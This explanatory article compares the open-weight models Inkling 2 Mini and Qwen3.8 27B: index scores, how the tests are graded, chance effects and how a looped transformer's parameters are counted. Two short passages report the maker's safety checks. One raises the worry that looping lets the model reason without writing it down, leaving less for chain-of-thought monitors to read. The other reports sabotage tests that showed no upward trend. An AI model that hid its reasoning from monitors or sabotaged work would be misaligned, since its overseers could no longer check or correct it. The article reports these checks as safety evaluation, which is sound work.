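# Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B: benchmark scores, token use and compute compared

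## The two models and the result reported in November 2026

Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B are language models, programs that take in text and images and write text in reply, such as answers to questions, software or commands for other programs. Thinking Machines Lab, a company in San Francisco, released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026. The Chinese technology group Alibaba had released Qwen3.8 27B on 14 August that year. Both are small for language models, and anyone can download either one and run it on a well-equipped personal computer.

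The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had results for Inkling 2 Mini on the day it came out. In *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), the firm gives it a score of 20, the same as Qwen3.8 27B, on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests. Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 38% more per task than Qwen3.8 27B, but it used less computation, cost less and took less time. Writing more normally increases all three.

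### Parameters, tokens and reasoning

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. A formula that predicts the price of a house as *a* times its floor area plus *b* has two parameters. Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion, hence the "27B" in its name. A computer normally holds all of a model's parameters in memory while the model runs, so the number of parameters and the bits used to store each one largely determine which machines can run it.

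The models process and produce text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. A model might split "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful". Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* equates 256,000 tokens with about 384 A4 pages in 12-point Arial, or about 670 tokens a page.

Output tokens are all the tokens a model writes, including any working before the answer. When a user asks for 17 × 24, for example, a current model may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. This working is called the model's chain of thought, and on a hard task it can run to many pages.

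The number of output tokens depends partly on the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons. Qwen3.8 27B has three levels, xhigh (the default), medium and low, and users can also switch reasoning off. Artificial Analysis measured scores of 20 at xhigh, 18 at medium, 16 at low and 10 with reasoning off. Running the whole index took 128 million output tokens at xhigh and 89.3 million at medium, so medium used 30% fewer tokens and scored two points lower. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model, warns on its model card that low effort can be counterproductive in long tasks, where insufficient analysis leads to failures and retries. Across the whole index, though, average time per task still fell with each reduction in effort.

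The comparison with Inkling 2 Mini uses Qwen3.8 27B at xhigh, the setting at which it scores highest and produces the most output tokens. The 38% gap in output tokens applies to that setting. It would be wider with Qwen3.8 27B at medium, but the two models' scores would no longer match.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

To produce a token, a model passes numbers through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. Qwen3.8 27B has 64 layers and is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. It does the same amount of computation for a comma as for a token in a difficult proof.

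Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The router picks 8 of the 128 experts, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, a software directory's summary of the company's model card. The other 120 still take up memory but do no computation for that token. Inkling 2 Mini is also a looped transformer, which means it runs its middle layers three times per token with the same weights. This adds back some of the computation that the routing saves.

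An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, also called weights, anyone can download and run. Ollama is a program for running models at home, and its library page *inkling-2-mini* offers the model as a 20GB file that starts with a single command. With a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the company keeps the parameters, and users send text to its service and get text back.

### Inkling 2 Mini and Thinking Machines Lab

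Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. The company emphasized how far customers could adapt Inkling to their own needs and did not present it as the strongest model available, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A smaller version followed two weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026).

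Thinking Machines began its second generation of Inkling models on 5 November with Inkling 2 Small. Despite its name, the model has 594 billion total parameters, according to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The company kept the weights closed at first, pending outside safety tests. Fifteen days later it released Inkling 2 Mini, which is less than a twentieth of the size. Mini's weights were public from the first day under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

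Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model has 26.4 billion parameters in total. It uses 3.4 billion of them for each token, or 5.4 billion counting the looped layers again on each pass. The model accepts text and images, and its context window (how much it can consider at once) is up to 1 million tokens, about 1,500 pages at the rate above. It takes up about 20GB of memory, and Ollama recommends a Mac with at least 32GB.

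Constantin (2026) reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that the lab shrank the model partway through training by removing two-thirds of its experts. The lab then retrained what was left on 1 trillion tokens from a larger internal Inkling model.

For publicity, the lab's researchers took the model on a flight, where it ran offline on a MacBook Pro with 48GB of memory and built a playable flight simulator in a few minutes. The lab chose this single example, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

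Thinking Machines is concerned that looping lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less to read for people who oversee the model through its chain of thought. In experiments with a research version of the model, the company found that the chain of thought grew shorter with more loops but stayed legible.

### Qwen3.8 27B and Alibaba

Alibaba's Qwen team is among the most prolific publishers of open-weight models. By the time it released Qwen3.8 27B, it had published more than 460, with over 3 billion downloads in total, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026). Qwen3.8 27B carries the Apache 2.0 licence. The far larger Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, also has public weights, but under a more restrictive licence. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing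 Limits* describes a $50 million threshold past which Max users must negotiate terms with Alibaba or move to its paid service.

Qwen lists text, images and video as inputs for Qwen3.8 27B, including one type that Inkling 2 Mini does not accept. Qwen3.8 27B has a shorter context window, at 262,144 tokens. Users can extend it to 1 million tokens by changing the configuration, though the Qwen team cautions that this may worsen results on shorter texts.

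The two models tied, but Inkling 2 Mini was released fourteen weeks after Qwen3.8 27B, which is a long time for small models in 2026. Alibaba released a newer model, Qwen4 35B A3B, within weeks of the comparison, and by early December Artificial Analysis was directing visitors to it instead of Qwen3.8 27B.

### The figures from Artificial Analysis

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron began Artificial Analysis in 2023, after Hill-Smith had trouble choosing a model for a legal assistant, according to AI Engineer's *Artificial Analysis*. The firm says it has benchmarked more than 500 models, and it tracks the speed and price of the services that run them. Its scores are better evidence than the makers' own tables because neither Thinking Machines nor Alibaba ran the tests. But the firm has a commercial stake in the industry, since it sells advice and custom benchmarking to technology providers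 and to the companies that buy from them.

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. The figures below come from its article of 20 November, and "per task" means an average over the tasks in the index.

| | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 20 | 20 |
| Output tokens per task | about 152,000 | about 110,000 |
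| Compute, with Inkling 2 Mini as 1 | 1 | about 2.8 |
| Cost per task | $0.59 | $3.53 |
| Time per task | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |

Inkling 2 Mini wrote the equivalent of about 230 pages per task on average, and Qwen3.8 27B about 165, counting 670 tokens as a page. The tasks are long assignments, and most have little in common with a quick question to a chatbot.

Artificial Analysis counted the tokens but estimated the compute by multiplying active parameters by tokens. It did not measure electricity or chip hours. The costs are based on what each maker charges for access through its own service. Someone who downloads the models and runs them at home won't pay these prices, and will also see different times.

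### Whether Qwen3.8 27B is the larger model

Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B are almost the same size, with 26.4 billion and 27.0 billion total parameters, a difference of about 2%. Artificial Analysis correctly states that Inkling 2 Mini matches Qwen3.8 27B with about a fifth as many active parameters. That gap applies only to active parameters, so the result does not show that a small model has caught up with a much larger one.

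Qwen3.8 27B applies five times as many parameters to each token as Inkling 2 Mini. It applies all 27.0 billion of its parameters, while Inkling 2 Mini applies 5.4 billion, counting repeated layers each time they are used.

A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how many parameters it applies to each token. Thinking Machines' comparison table also includes Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which has 124.5 billion total parameters and applies 12.0 billion per token. It has more than four times as many parameters to hold in memory as Qwen3.8 27B, but does less than half as much computation per token.

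The memory a model needs depends on its total parameter count. At 16 bits per parameter, Inkling 2 Mini would need about 53GB and Qwen3.8 27B 54GB. Inkling 2 Mini fits into 20GB because Thinking Machines stores most of its parameters in 4 bits, and compressed copies of Qwen3.8 27B likewise run on consumer graphics cards, as 凤凰网科技 notes. Thinking Machines says that looping improves its model's reasoning but does not let it store more knowledge, which depends mostly on total parameters. The amount of calculation per token, and therefore much of the difference in speed, depends on the number of parameters in use.

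### What to check before relying on the table

Each line of the table depends on a choice by Artificial Analysis or one of the makers, and a careful reader would go through these choices in roughly this order.

1. What does a score of 20 mean? The same Qwen model had 52 on the same index in August, as Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted at the time. The tests in the index had changed by November, so a score means little without its version.

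2. Which parameters does a given figure count? Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) gives the model 3 billion active parameters, while Ollama gives it 5.4 billion. The two figures treat the repeated layers differently.

3. Does the compute figure follow from the others? Multiplying output tokens by the parameters in use gives a gap of about 3.6 times, where Artificial Analysis reports 2.8.

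4. How stable are the cost and the time? By 4 December Artificial Analysis listed 27.9 minutes per task for Qwen3.8 27B, down from 38.2 two weeks before, with the cost unchanged at $3.53.

5. Do the models tie on the separate tests, or only on average? Thinking Machines itself reports that Inkling 2 Mini leads on some coding benchmarks and trails Qwen3.8 27B on others.

6. How do other models compare? Nanbeige4.3-33B, another open-weight model, also scores 20. GPT-6 Luna, at its highest effort, scores 28 for $0.15 per task, about a quarter of what Inkling 2 Mini costs.

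## Checking what a score of 20 means

Both scores of 20 come from version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2026. This version combines nine tests on a scale from 0 to 100, and no model comes close to 100. When version 5 came out on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### The nine tests

Artificial Analysis divides the tests among the four categories as follows.

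| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | 5 |
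| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 |

In AA-Briefcase, a model does office work from simulated business projects that last several weeks. It searches spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, then produces a report or other files. AutomationBench-AA covers routine jobs in simulated versions of Gmail, Salesforce and similar software, and GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents.

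FrontierCode tests whether a model can make changes to real open-source software that the project's maintainers would accept. In Terminal-Bench, a model does programming, system administration and security tasks by typing commands. Terminal-Bench-Science uses the same format for research tasks in fields from biology to earth science. CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems.

The general category is closer to an exam. AA-Omniscience has factual questions on 42 topics. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge.

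In six of the nine tests, which carry 70% of the weight, models use tools over many steps, so the index mostly measures how well a model finishes long assignments on its own. The tests are mainly in English and text-based, though some include images. The index therefore provides little information about how either model handles other languages, such as Chinese, or about video input, which only Qwen3.8 27B accepts.

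A single task affects the index score far more in some tests than in others. Each of the 40 CritPt problems is worth 0.25 index points, while each AA-Omniscience question is worth about 0.005.

### Running and grading the tests

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions, without worked examples. For the longer tasks, it connects the model to a harness, a program that runs the model's commands on an isolated computer and returns the results. The model then issues its next command, and this can continue for up to 500 turns in AA-Briefcase and 1,000 in Terminal-Bench-Science.

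When a test allows several attempts at each task, the score is usually the average over all attempts. A model that solves a physics problem in two of five attempts gets 40% of the credit for it.

Ordinary software grades tests worth 40% of the index. Each Terminal-Bench task, for example, has its own set of checks, and the model's work must pass them all. Language models do some or all of the grading for the other 60%, including the business reports in AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis uses graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A grader may favour work by models from its own family, and Artificial Analysis takes some care over this, but none of the graders comes from Alibaba or Thinking Machines.

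On several of the tests, one mistake can reduce a model's score for a task to zero. A model gets zero on an AutomationBench-AA task if it breaks a single rule. A GDP.pdf answer counts only if it meets every criterion, and each task has about 13.

### How the points add up

Artificial Analysis puts each test result on a scale from 0 to 100 and multiplies it by the test's weight. A model that passes 10% of the attempts in Terminal-Bench-Science gets 1.5 of the 15 points available there.

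A score of 20 does not mean that a model completed a fifth of the tasks, because some components don't measure completion. AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses between pairs of competitors into a number. Artificial Analysis combines comparisons of two models' work on the same task with the results of pass/fail checks. It sets the scale so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a rating of 1,000, and then converts each rating for the index:

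(Elo − 500) / 2,000

A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, or 25%, and adds 25% × 15 = 3.75 points. A rating of 500 or less adds nothing.

In AA-Omniscience, correct answers are worth up to 10 points and avoiding hallucination is worth up to 5. Hallucination here means giving a wrong answer instead of admitting to not knowing. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would get all 5 points for avoiding hallucination, a quarter of Inkling 2 Mini's total.

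### Why Qwen3.8 27B went from 52 to 20

When Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August, Willison called it "a truly astonishing model" because it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and came within a point of open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Three months later, the same model scored 20 after Artificial Analysis replaced or revised every test in the index.

The August score is from version 4.1.1 of the index, for which Artificial Analysis listed nine tests. Five of those tests have since left the index, and newer versions have replaced the other four.

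| Version | Date in 2026 | New or upgraded | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | New grader models, update to τ³-Banking | None |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, AA-LCR v1.1 | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | 7 September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (from 2.1), AutomationBench-AA | τ³-Banking |
| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 hard subset, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |
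| 5.0.1 | November | Improved grading of CritPt | None |

GPQA Diamond was dropped because the best models scored too high for it to distinguish between them, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in September. It has multiple-choice science questions with four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Guessing would not score that high on any of the tests added later.

Artificial Analysis also wanted to make it harder for companies to tune their models to the tests. The share of the index based on private questions or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2. It reached 45% in version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis, and 60% in version 5.

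A model's CritPt score can fall even if the model stays the same, because the problems have changed. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 problems in the revised set, the ones that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solves 24 of the 70 would score 34%. If 20 of those 24 were among the dropped problems, it would solve only 4 of the remaining 40 and score 10%.

Terminal-Bench-Science lowers the scores of open-weight models in particular. When version 5 came out, most of the open-weight models Artificial Analysis had tested scored below 10%, and the best, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 13%. The test makes up 15% of the index, so a model that scores 13% or less on it loses at least 13 of the index's 100 points.

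Other models also lost points, but by different amounts. Claude Opus 5 fell 12 points, from 63 on version 4.1.1 to 51 on version 4.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the two large models in Willison's comparison, fell 17 points, from 53 to 36. Old scores can't be converted to new ones with a fixed formula, because the size of the drop depends on which tests a model was good at.

Qwen3.8 27B's drop of 32 points is still large. Small models may be weaker on long, difficult tasks than the older tests suggested, or Qwen3.8 27B may have done well partly because the older tests were public, and lost that advantage when private ones were added. Artificial Analysis made the tests harder and more private at the same time, so comparing the two totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

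The same problem affects Thinking Machines' own models. Inkling Small scored 40 on version 4.1 at its launch in July, but Artificial Analysis' November article on Inkling 2 Small implies that Inkling Small scores 13 on the current index. Comparing the old 40 with Inkling 2 Mini's 20 would make the newer model look half as good, when it is 7 points ahead on the current index. Comparing Qwen3.8 27B's 52 with Inkling 2 Mini's 20 would be the same mistake.

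These revisions are routine. In January, version 4.0 dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, VentureBeat reported. By late November, Artificial Analysis' page for Qwen3.8 27B was using version 5.0.2, which has a newer Terminal-Bench, and the model's score was still 20.

### Two ways to get the same average

A tie on the index means only that two models have the same average under the index's weighting. The two invented models below both score 20, with each category counting for a quarter.

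| Category | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 20 | 30 |
| Coding | 30 | 5 |
| Science | 10 | 5 |
| General | 20 | 40 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

Model A's four category scores add up to 80, as do Model B's, so each model's overall score is 80 / 4 = 20. A programmer would still much prefer Model A, which scores six times as high on coding. Someone who wanted a model for factual questions would prefer Model B.

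The tie also depends on the weights. If coding counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the scores would be:

- Model A: 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × (20 + 10 + 20) = 22
- Model B: 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × (30 + 5 + 40) = 17

Equal weights are a reasonable choice for a general index, but not the only one. Few people divide their use of a model evenly between physics, office work, programming and exam questions. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of coding from 20% in version 4.3 to 25% in version 5.

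Real models commonly score unevenly across categories. Raschka (2026) calculated category scores for Mistral Large 4, which has a total score of 26.0. It scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Its highest category score is about three times its lowest.

Even on one test, two models with the same score may have passed different tasks. Each could pass 14 of the 70 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks with none in common.

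The tie shows only that, across this mix of work and with this weighting, the strengths and weaknesses of Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B add up to about the same total. That is useful to someone who needs a general-purpose model and doesn't yet know what for, but anyone with a specific job in mind needs the individual results.

### Rounding and chance

Artificial Analysis published both scores as whole numbers. If it rounded them in the usual way, a 20 could be anything from 19.5 to just under 20.5, so the two models could be almost a full point apart. Raschka's gallery lists totals to one decimal place for some models, but its data dates from 2 November, before the release of Inkling 2 Mini.

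Chance also affects the scores. Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Artificial Analysis gives no margin of error for the index as a whole on its methodology page. It does calculate 95% confidence intervals for AA-Briefcase ratings, as its *Mercury 2.5* mentions, but that test makes up only 15% of the index.

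The number of attempts gives a rough estimate of how much the score varies by chance. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks with three attempts each, or 210 attempts. A model with a 20% chance of passing each attempt would pass 42 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(210 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5.8 passes. That is 2.8% of the attempts, or about 0.4 index points at the benchmark's 15% weight.

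The same calculation for the other tests, leaving out AA-Briefcase, gives a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for one model's total and about 1 point for the difference between two models' totals. The totals of two equally capable models would differ by at least a point roughly three times in ten.

This estimate is only an approximation. Assuming a 20% chance on every attempt overstates the randomness, since a real model passes some tasks nearly every time and never passes others. But the estimate leaves out chance in AA-Briefcase and mistakes by the graders. It also doesn't account for how the models would do on a different selection of tasks, which matters for a test with only 40 problems.

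A one-point difference in score can depend on how Artificial Analysis marks the answers. When the firm changed three grader models and updated τ³-Banking in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but one model, Muse Spark 1.2, gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Those changes affected the older tests, and the firm chose the new graders because they agreed well with human judgment.

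Rounding or noise could therefore easily have produced the tie, and either model might be slightly better. Reporting the scores to one decimal place would not show which. If Inkling 2 Mini had scored 20.3 and Qwen3.8 27B 19.8, for instance, the difference would be about half of what chance alone typically produces. A true gap of 4 or 5 points, however, would be very unlikely to produce a tie.

### Whether the test conditions were the same

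Qwen3.8 27B scored 20 at its xhigh effort setting, but the article that reports the tie doesn't give the effort setting for Inkling 2 Mini. The setting can change a score by much more than chance does. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 at low effort and 58 at its maximum. If Artificial Analysis ran Inkling 2 Mini below its highest setting, the model's best score could be above 20.

No effort setting gives a neutral comparison of the two models, because each company defines its own settings. "High" at one company may involve more reasoning than "xhigh" at another. Comparing each model's best score is a sensible alternative, as long as the comparison includes the tokens and compute each model used.

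The tasks, instructions and graders are the same for both models, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model on CritPt when it moved to version 5.0.1. Some settings vary. The firm lets each reasoning model write up to the maximum length its maker allows, and sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, to 0.6 unless the maker recommends another value. This is probably fairer than using identical settings, which could put a model at a disadvantage if its maker had designed it for different ones.

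The models' context windows may affect their results on the two Terminal-Bench tests, which together carry 25% of the weight. The tests' harness keeps the full record of commands and results in the model's context and never summarizes it. Qwen3.8 27B's default window is only about a quarter the size of Inkling 2 Mini's, so it would run out of space first on a very long task. Most people would run the model with that default window and face the same limitation.

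A smaller difference comes from AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, while the ratings on its website can keep changing as it makes more comparisons. It added Qwen3.8 27B and Inkling 2 Mini at different times, so their frozen ratings come from comparisons with somewhat different sets of opponents. A rating would have to be off by about 133 Elo points to change the index by one point.

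## Counting the parameters of a model that repeats its layers

Published figures for Inkling 2 Mini's size range from 3.1 billion to 26.4 billion parameters. They can all be correct because they are counts of different things. Only one of them supports the claim that the model has a fifth as many active parameters as Qwen3.8 27B.

### One token's route through each model

Inkling 2 Mini begins by converting a token into a long row of numbers. Each layer takes in this row and produces an updated one, and the model uses the last layer's row to choose the next token. Constantin describes the 24 layers as four blocks of six, of which the middle two repeat. The software company Unsloth, in *Inkling 2 Mini - Run Locally Guide*, numbers the repeated layers 6 to 17, counting from 0. A token therefore takes this route:

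1. Layers 0 to 5 run once, which makes 6 steps.
2. Layers 6 to 17 run three times, with the output of layer 17 going back into layer 6 after the first and second passes. This makes 36 steps.
3. Layers 18 to 23 run once, which makes another 6 steps.

The model stores 24 layers but performs 6 + 36 + 6 = 48 layer applications. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the router then sends the token through 8 of the 128 experts.

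A repeated layer has the same parameters on every pass but a different input, so it can produce a different output each time. An old method for finding square roots works similarly. To find the square root of 2, the method starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with (*x* + 2/*x*) / 2. Starting from 1, the same formula gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, each closer to the correct value of about 1.414214.

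Qwen3.8 27B runs each of its 64 layers once. In 16 of them it uses full attention, which compares the current token with every earlier one, so the work grows as the text gets longer. The other 48 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. This is cheaper on long texts, but the summary can lose details. (It is a coincidence that Inkling 2 Mini also has 48 layer applications.)

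Even with its loops, Inkling 2 Mini takes fewer steps per token than Qwen3.8 27B, and the parameter counts show that each step is also much smaller.

### Where 3.4 billion and 5.4 billion come from

Of Inkling 2 Mini's 26.4 billion total parameters, Thinking Machines counts 3.4 billion as active. The experts account for almost all of the difference. Each token skips 120 of the 128 experts in a layer, or 15/16 of them, and the skipped parameters come to 26.4 − 3.4 = 23.0 billion. If the experts are all the same size, together they hold:

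23.0 ÷ (15/16) ≈ 24.5 billion parameters

That leaves about 1.9 billion for the parts that every token uses.

The 3.4 billion figure counts the looped layers once. Each extra pass adds about 1 billion parameters, according to TrustList's summary of the model card, and there are two extra passes:

3.4 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 5.4 billion

The 12 looped layers use about 1.0 billion parameters per pass, and the rest of the model uses 2.4 billion. If the 12 layers outside the loop are the same size as those inside it, they use another 1.0 billion. The remaining 1.4 billion would be outside the layers, for example in the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back.

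One layer application in Inkling 2 Mini uses about 83 million parameters (1.0 billion / 12). In Qwen3.8 27B, it uses at most about 420 million (27.0 billion / 64). Qwen3.8 27B makes a third more layer applications per token, and each uses about five times as many parameters.

### Why one source has 3.4 billion and another 3.1 billion

Artificial Analysis gives a lower figure of 3.1 billion unique weights "per text token", probably because it excludes Inkling 2 Mini's vision component, which converts images into a form the layers can use. Unsloth offers this component as a separate 639MB file. The file uses 2 bytes per parameter, so it holds about 0.32 billion parameters, close to the 0.3 billion gap between the two counts.

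Thinking Machines therefore probably counts the vision component, while Artificial Analysis leaves it out because text doesn't pass through it. This is an inference from the size of a file, and counting the token tables differently could produce a gap about as large.

If the 5.4 billion also includes the vision component, a text token uses about 5.1 billion effective active parameters. Qwen3.8 27B's 27.0 billion would then be 5.3 times as many, which still rounds to five.

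Both lower figures are for a single pass through the layers. *Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives 3.4 billion active weights "per pass". The router receives a different input on each pass and may pick different experts, so a token that went through new experts on the second and third passes would use more than 3.4 billion distinct parameters in total, though no more than 5.4 billion.

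### Which count to use

Memory use depends on the total parameter count. Some coverage of the release mistook the 5.4 billion active parameters, often written "5.4B", for a file size of 5.4GB. Ollama's file is 20GB, or about 6 bits per parameter. A 5.4GB file would have only 1.6 bits per parameter. Even Unsloth's heavily compressed "1-bit" copy is 7.76GB.

Looping saves memory compared with storing 48 separate layers. Inkling 2 Mini's 24 layers hold roughly 25 billion parameters, so the 12 looped ones hold about 12.5 billion. Replacing the repeated passes with two more sets of 12 layers would add about 25 billion parameters, for a total of about 51 billion, nearly twice the actual size.

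Running one layer three times takes about as much arithmetic as running three separate layers of the same size once each, so looping saves memory but not computation. The effective count of 5.4 billion parameters is therefore the right one for computation. Hugging Face writes that the loop makes the model work as if it had more parameters, which fairly describes its computation but not its memory. Thinking Machines also counts a repeated layer each time it runs when estimating how fast a computer can read the parameters from memory.

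The choice of count considerably changes the comparison with Qwen3.8 27B. That model is dense and has no loops, so it has 27.0 billion parameters by every count.

| Inkling 2 Mini's parameters | Billions | Qwen3.8 27B has | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 26.4 | 1.02 times as many | Memory |
| Effective active | 5.4 | 5.0 times as many | Computation per token |
| Unique active (Thinking Machines) | 3.4 | 7.9 times as many | Size of a single pass |
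| Unique active (Artificial Analysis) | 3.1 | 8.7 times as many | Size of a single pass, text only |

Artificial Analysis used the effective count for its claim of "~5x fewer active parameters". This is the highest of the active counts for Inkling 2 Mini, and the fairest. Using 3.4 billion instead would make it eight times fewer, but that count leaves out the two extra passes, which make up 37% of the effective count.

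Even the effective count only approximates the computation required. No parameter count includes the computation used to compare a token with earlier ones, which increases with the length of the text.

### Earlier looped models

Researchers at Google, DeepMind and the University of Amsterdam introduced the Universal Transformer in 2018. It applies the same layer repeatedly and can stop sooner for some tokens than for others, so that easy parts of a text take less computation.

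Huginn, a research model from 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters in eight layers. Two layers run at the start and two at the end, and the four in between form a loop. Its developers varied the number of passes through the loop at random during training, with an average of about 32. At 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

Later that year, researchers at ByteDance and several universities released two Ouro models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, that run their whole stack of layers four times. The models matched or beat much larger ordinary models on a range of benchmarks.

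Inkling 2 Mini keeps some layers outside the loop, as Huginn does, and makes only a few passes through it, as Ouro does. It is also a mixture-of-experts model. Unsloth considers it the first powerful open model with a looped design.

### What the extra passes improve

Thinking Machines tested a version of the model without loops. Constantin reports that it cost 7.5% less to train but needed 2.4 times as much computation at run time to match the looped version.

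The unlooped version presumably caught up by generating more tokens. If it used 3.4 billion parameters per token, it would have needed about 3.8 times as many tokens (2.4 × 5.4 / 3.4) to use that much computation.

The 7.5% saving in training is smaller than one might expect, since the model would do about 37% less computation per token without the two extra passes, in both training and use. Thinking Machines may have used loops for only part of the training, or the two versions may have differed in other ways. The result is encouraging for looping, but it may not be the effect of the loop alone.

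Thinking Machines also says that looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. Looping can shorten Inkling 2 Mini's answers compared with the same model without loops, even though the model still writes about 38% more than Qwen3.8 27B, which applies five times as many parameters to each token.

### Experiments with a variable number of passes

For a closer look at looping, Thinking Machines built a separate research model that can run with different numbers of passes. Researchers can give it the same task with one pass and then with three, without changing any of its parameters. The company reported these results:

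| Measure | Effect of more passes |
|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning | Rose from 16 seconds at one pass to 37 at three |
| Serial reasoning benchmark | Kept improving up to ten passes |
| Long-context benchmarks (GraphWalks BFS, MRCR v2) | Improved |
| Factual knowledge benchmarks (AA-Omniscience, SimpleQA Verified, SimpleVQA, WorldVQA) | Did not improve |
| Chain of thought | Grew shorter but stayed legible |
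| Tests of agentic sabotage | No upward trend |

A model's time horizon usually means how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In this test the model had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Its time horizon was about 2.3 times as long with three passes as with one.

The improvements are in tasks that require several steps. In GraphWalks BFS, for example, a model gets a long list of connections in a network and must work out which points can be reached by following them. It must find the first set of connections before it can look for the second, so applying layers more times lets it take more steps. In MRCR v2, a model must find one particular passage among several similar ones in a long conversation.

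Repetition doesn't supply facts a model hasn't stored, just as repeating the square-root formula produces more digits of √2 but would never produce a stranger's phone number. The Ouro researchers also found that looping did not increase how much their models could store, though it did help the models combine the facts they had. Their agreement with Thinking Machines makes the result on knowledge more convincing.

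The size of the gains is less certain. A model that has to work with different numbers of passes may do worse at one pass than a model designed for only one. If so, the rise from 16 to 37 seconds could overstate what looping adds to an ordinary model. Inkling 2 Mini always makes three passes, so its gains may be larger or smaller.

The experiments also can't show how much looping contributed to the tie with Qwen3.8 27B. Inkling 2 Mini had other advantages, including retraining with a larger Inkling model. To separate these effects, Artificial Analysis would need to run its index on a version of Inkling 2 Mini with the same training but no loops.

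### How many passes are worthwhile

Each extra pass through the loop adds compute. As estimated from the figures above, the model uses 2.4 billion parameters outside the loop and 1.0 billion for each pass.

| Passes | Layer applications | Effective active parameters | Qwen3.8 27B has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 3.4 billion | 7.9 times as many |
| 3 | 48 | 5.4 billion | 5.0 times as many |
| 5 | 72 | 7.4 billion | 3.6 times as many |
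| 10 | 132 | 12.4 billion | 2.2 times as many |

Only the row with three passes describes the released model. The others show what the same design would require.

A fourth pass would raise the computation per token by about 19%, from 5.4 to 6.4 billion parameter uses. To keep total computation the same, the model would have to reach the same score with about 16% fewer tokens. A higher score with the same number of tokens could also justify the extra computation.

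The variable-loop model improved on the serial reasoning benchmark up to ten passes, twice as many as it used in training. Looping should help most on that kind of test, so ten passes may not be worthwhile for office work or factual questions. The Ouro models, which were trained with four passes, became somewhat less accurate on standard benchmarks when they used more.

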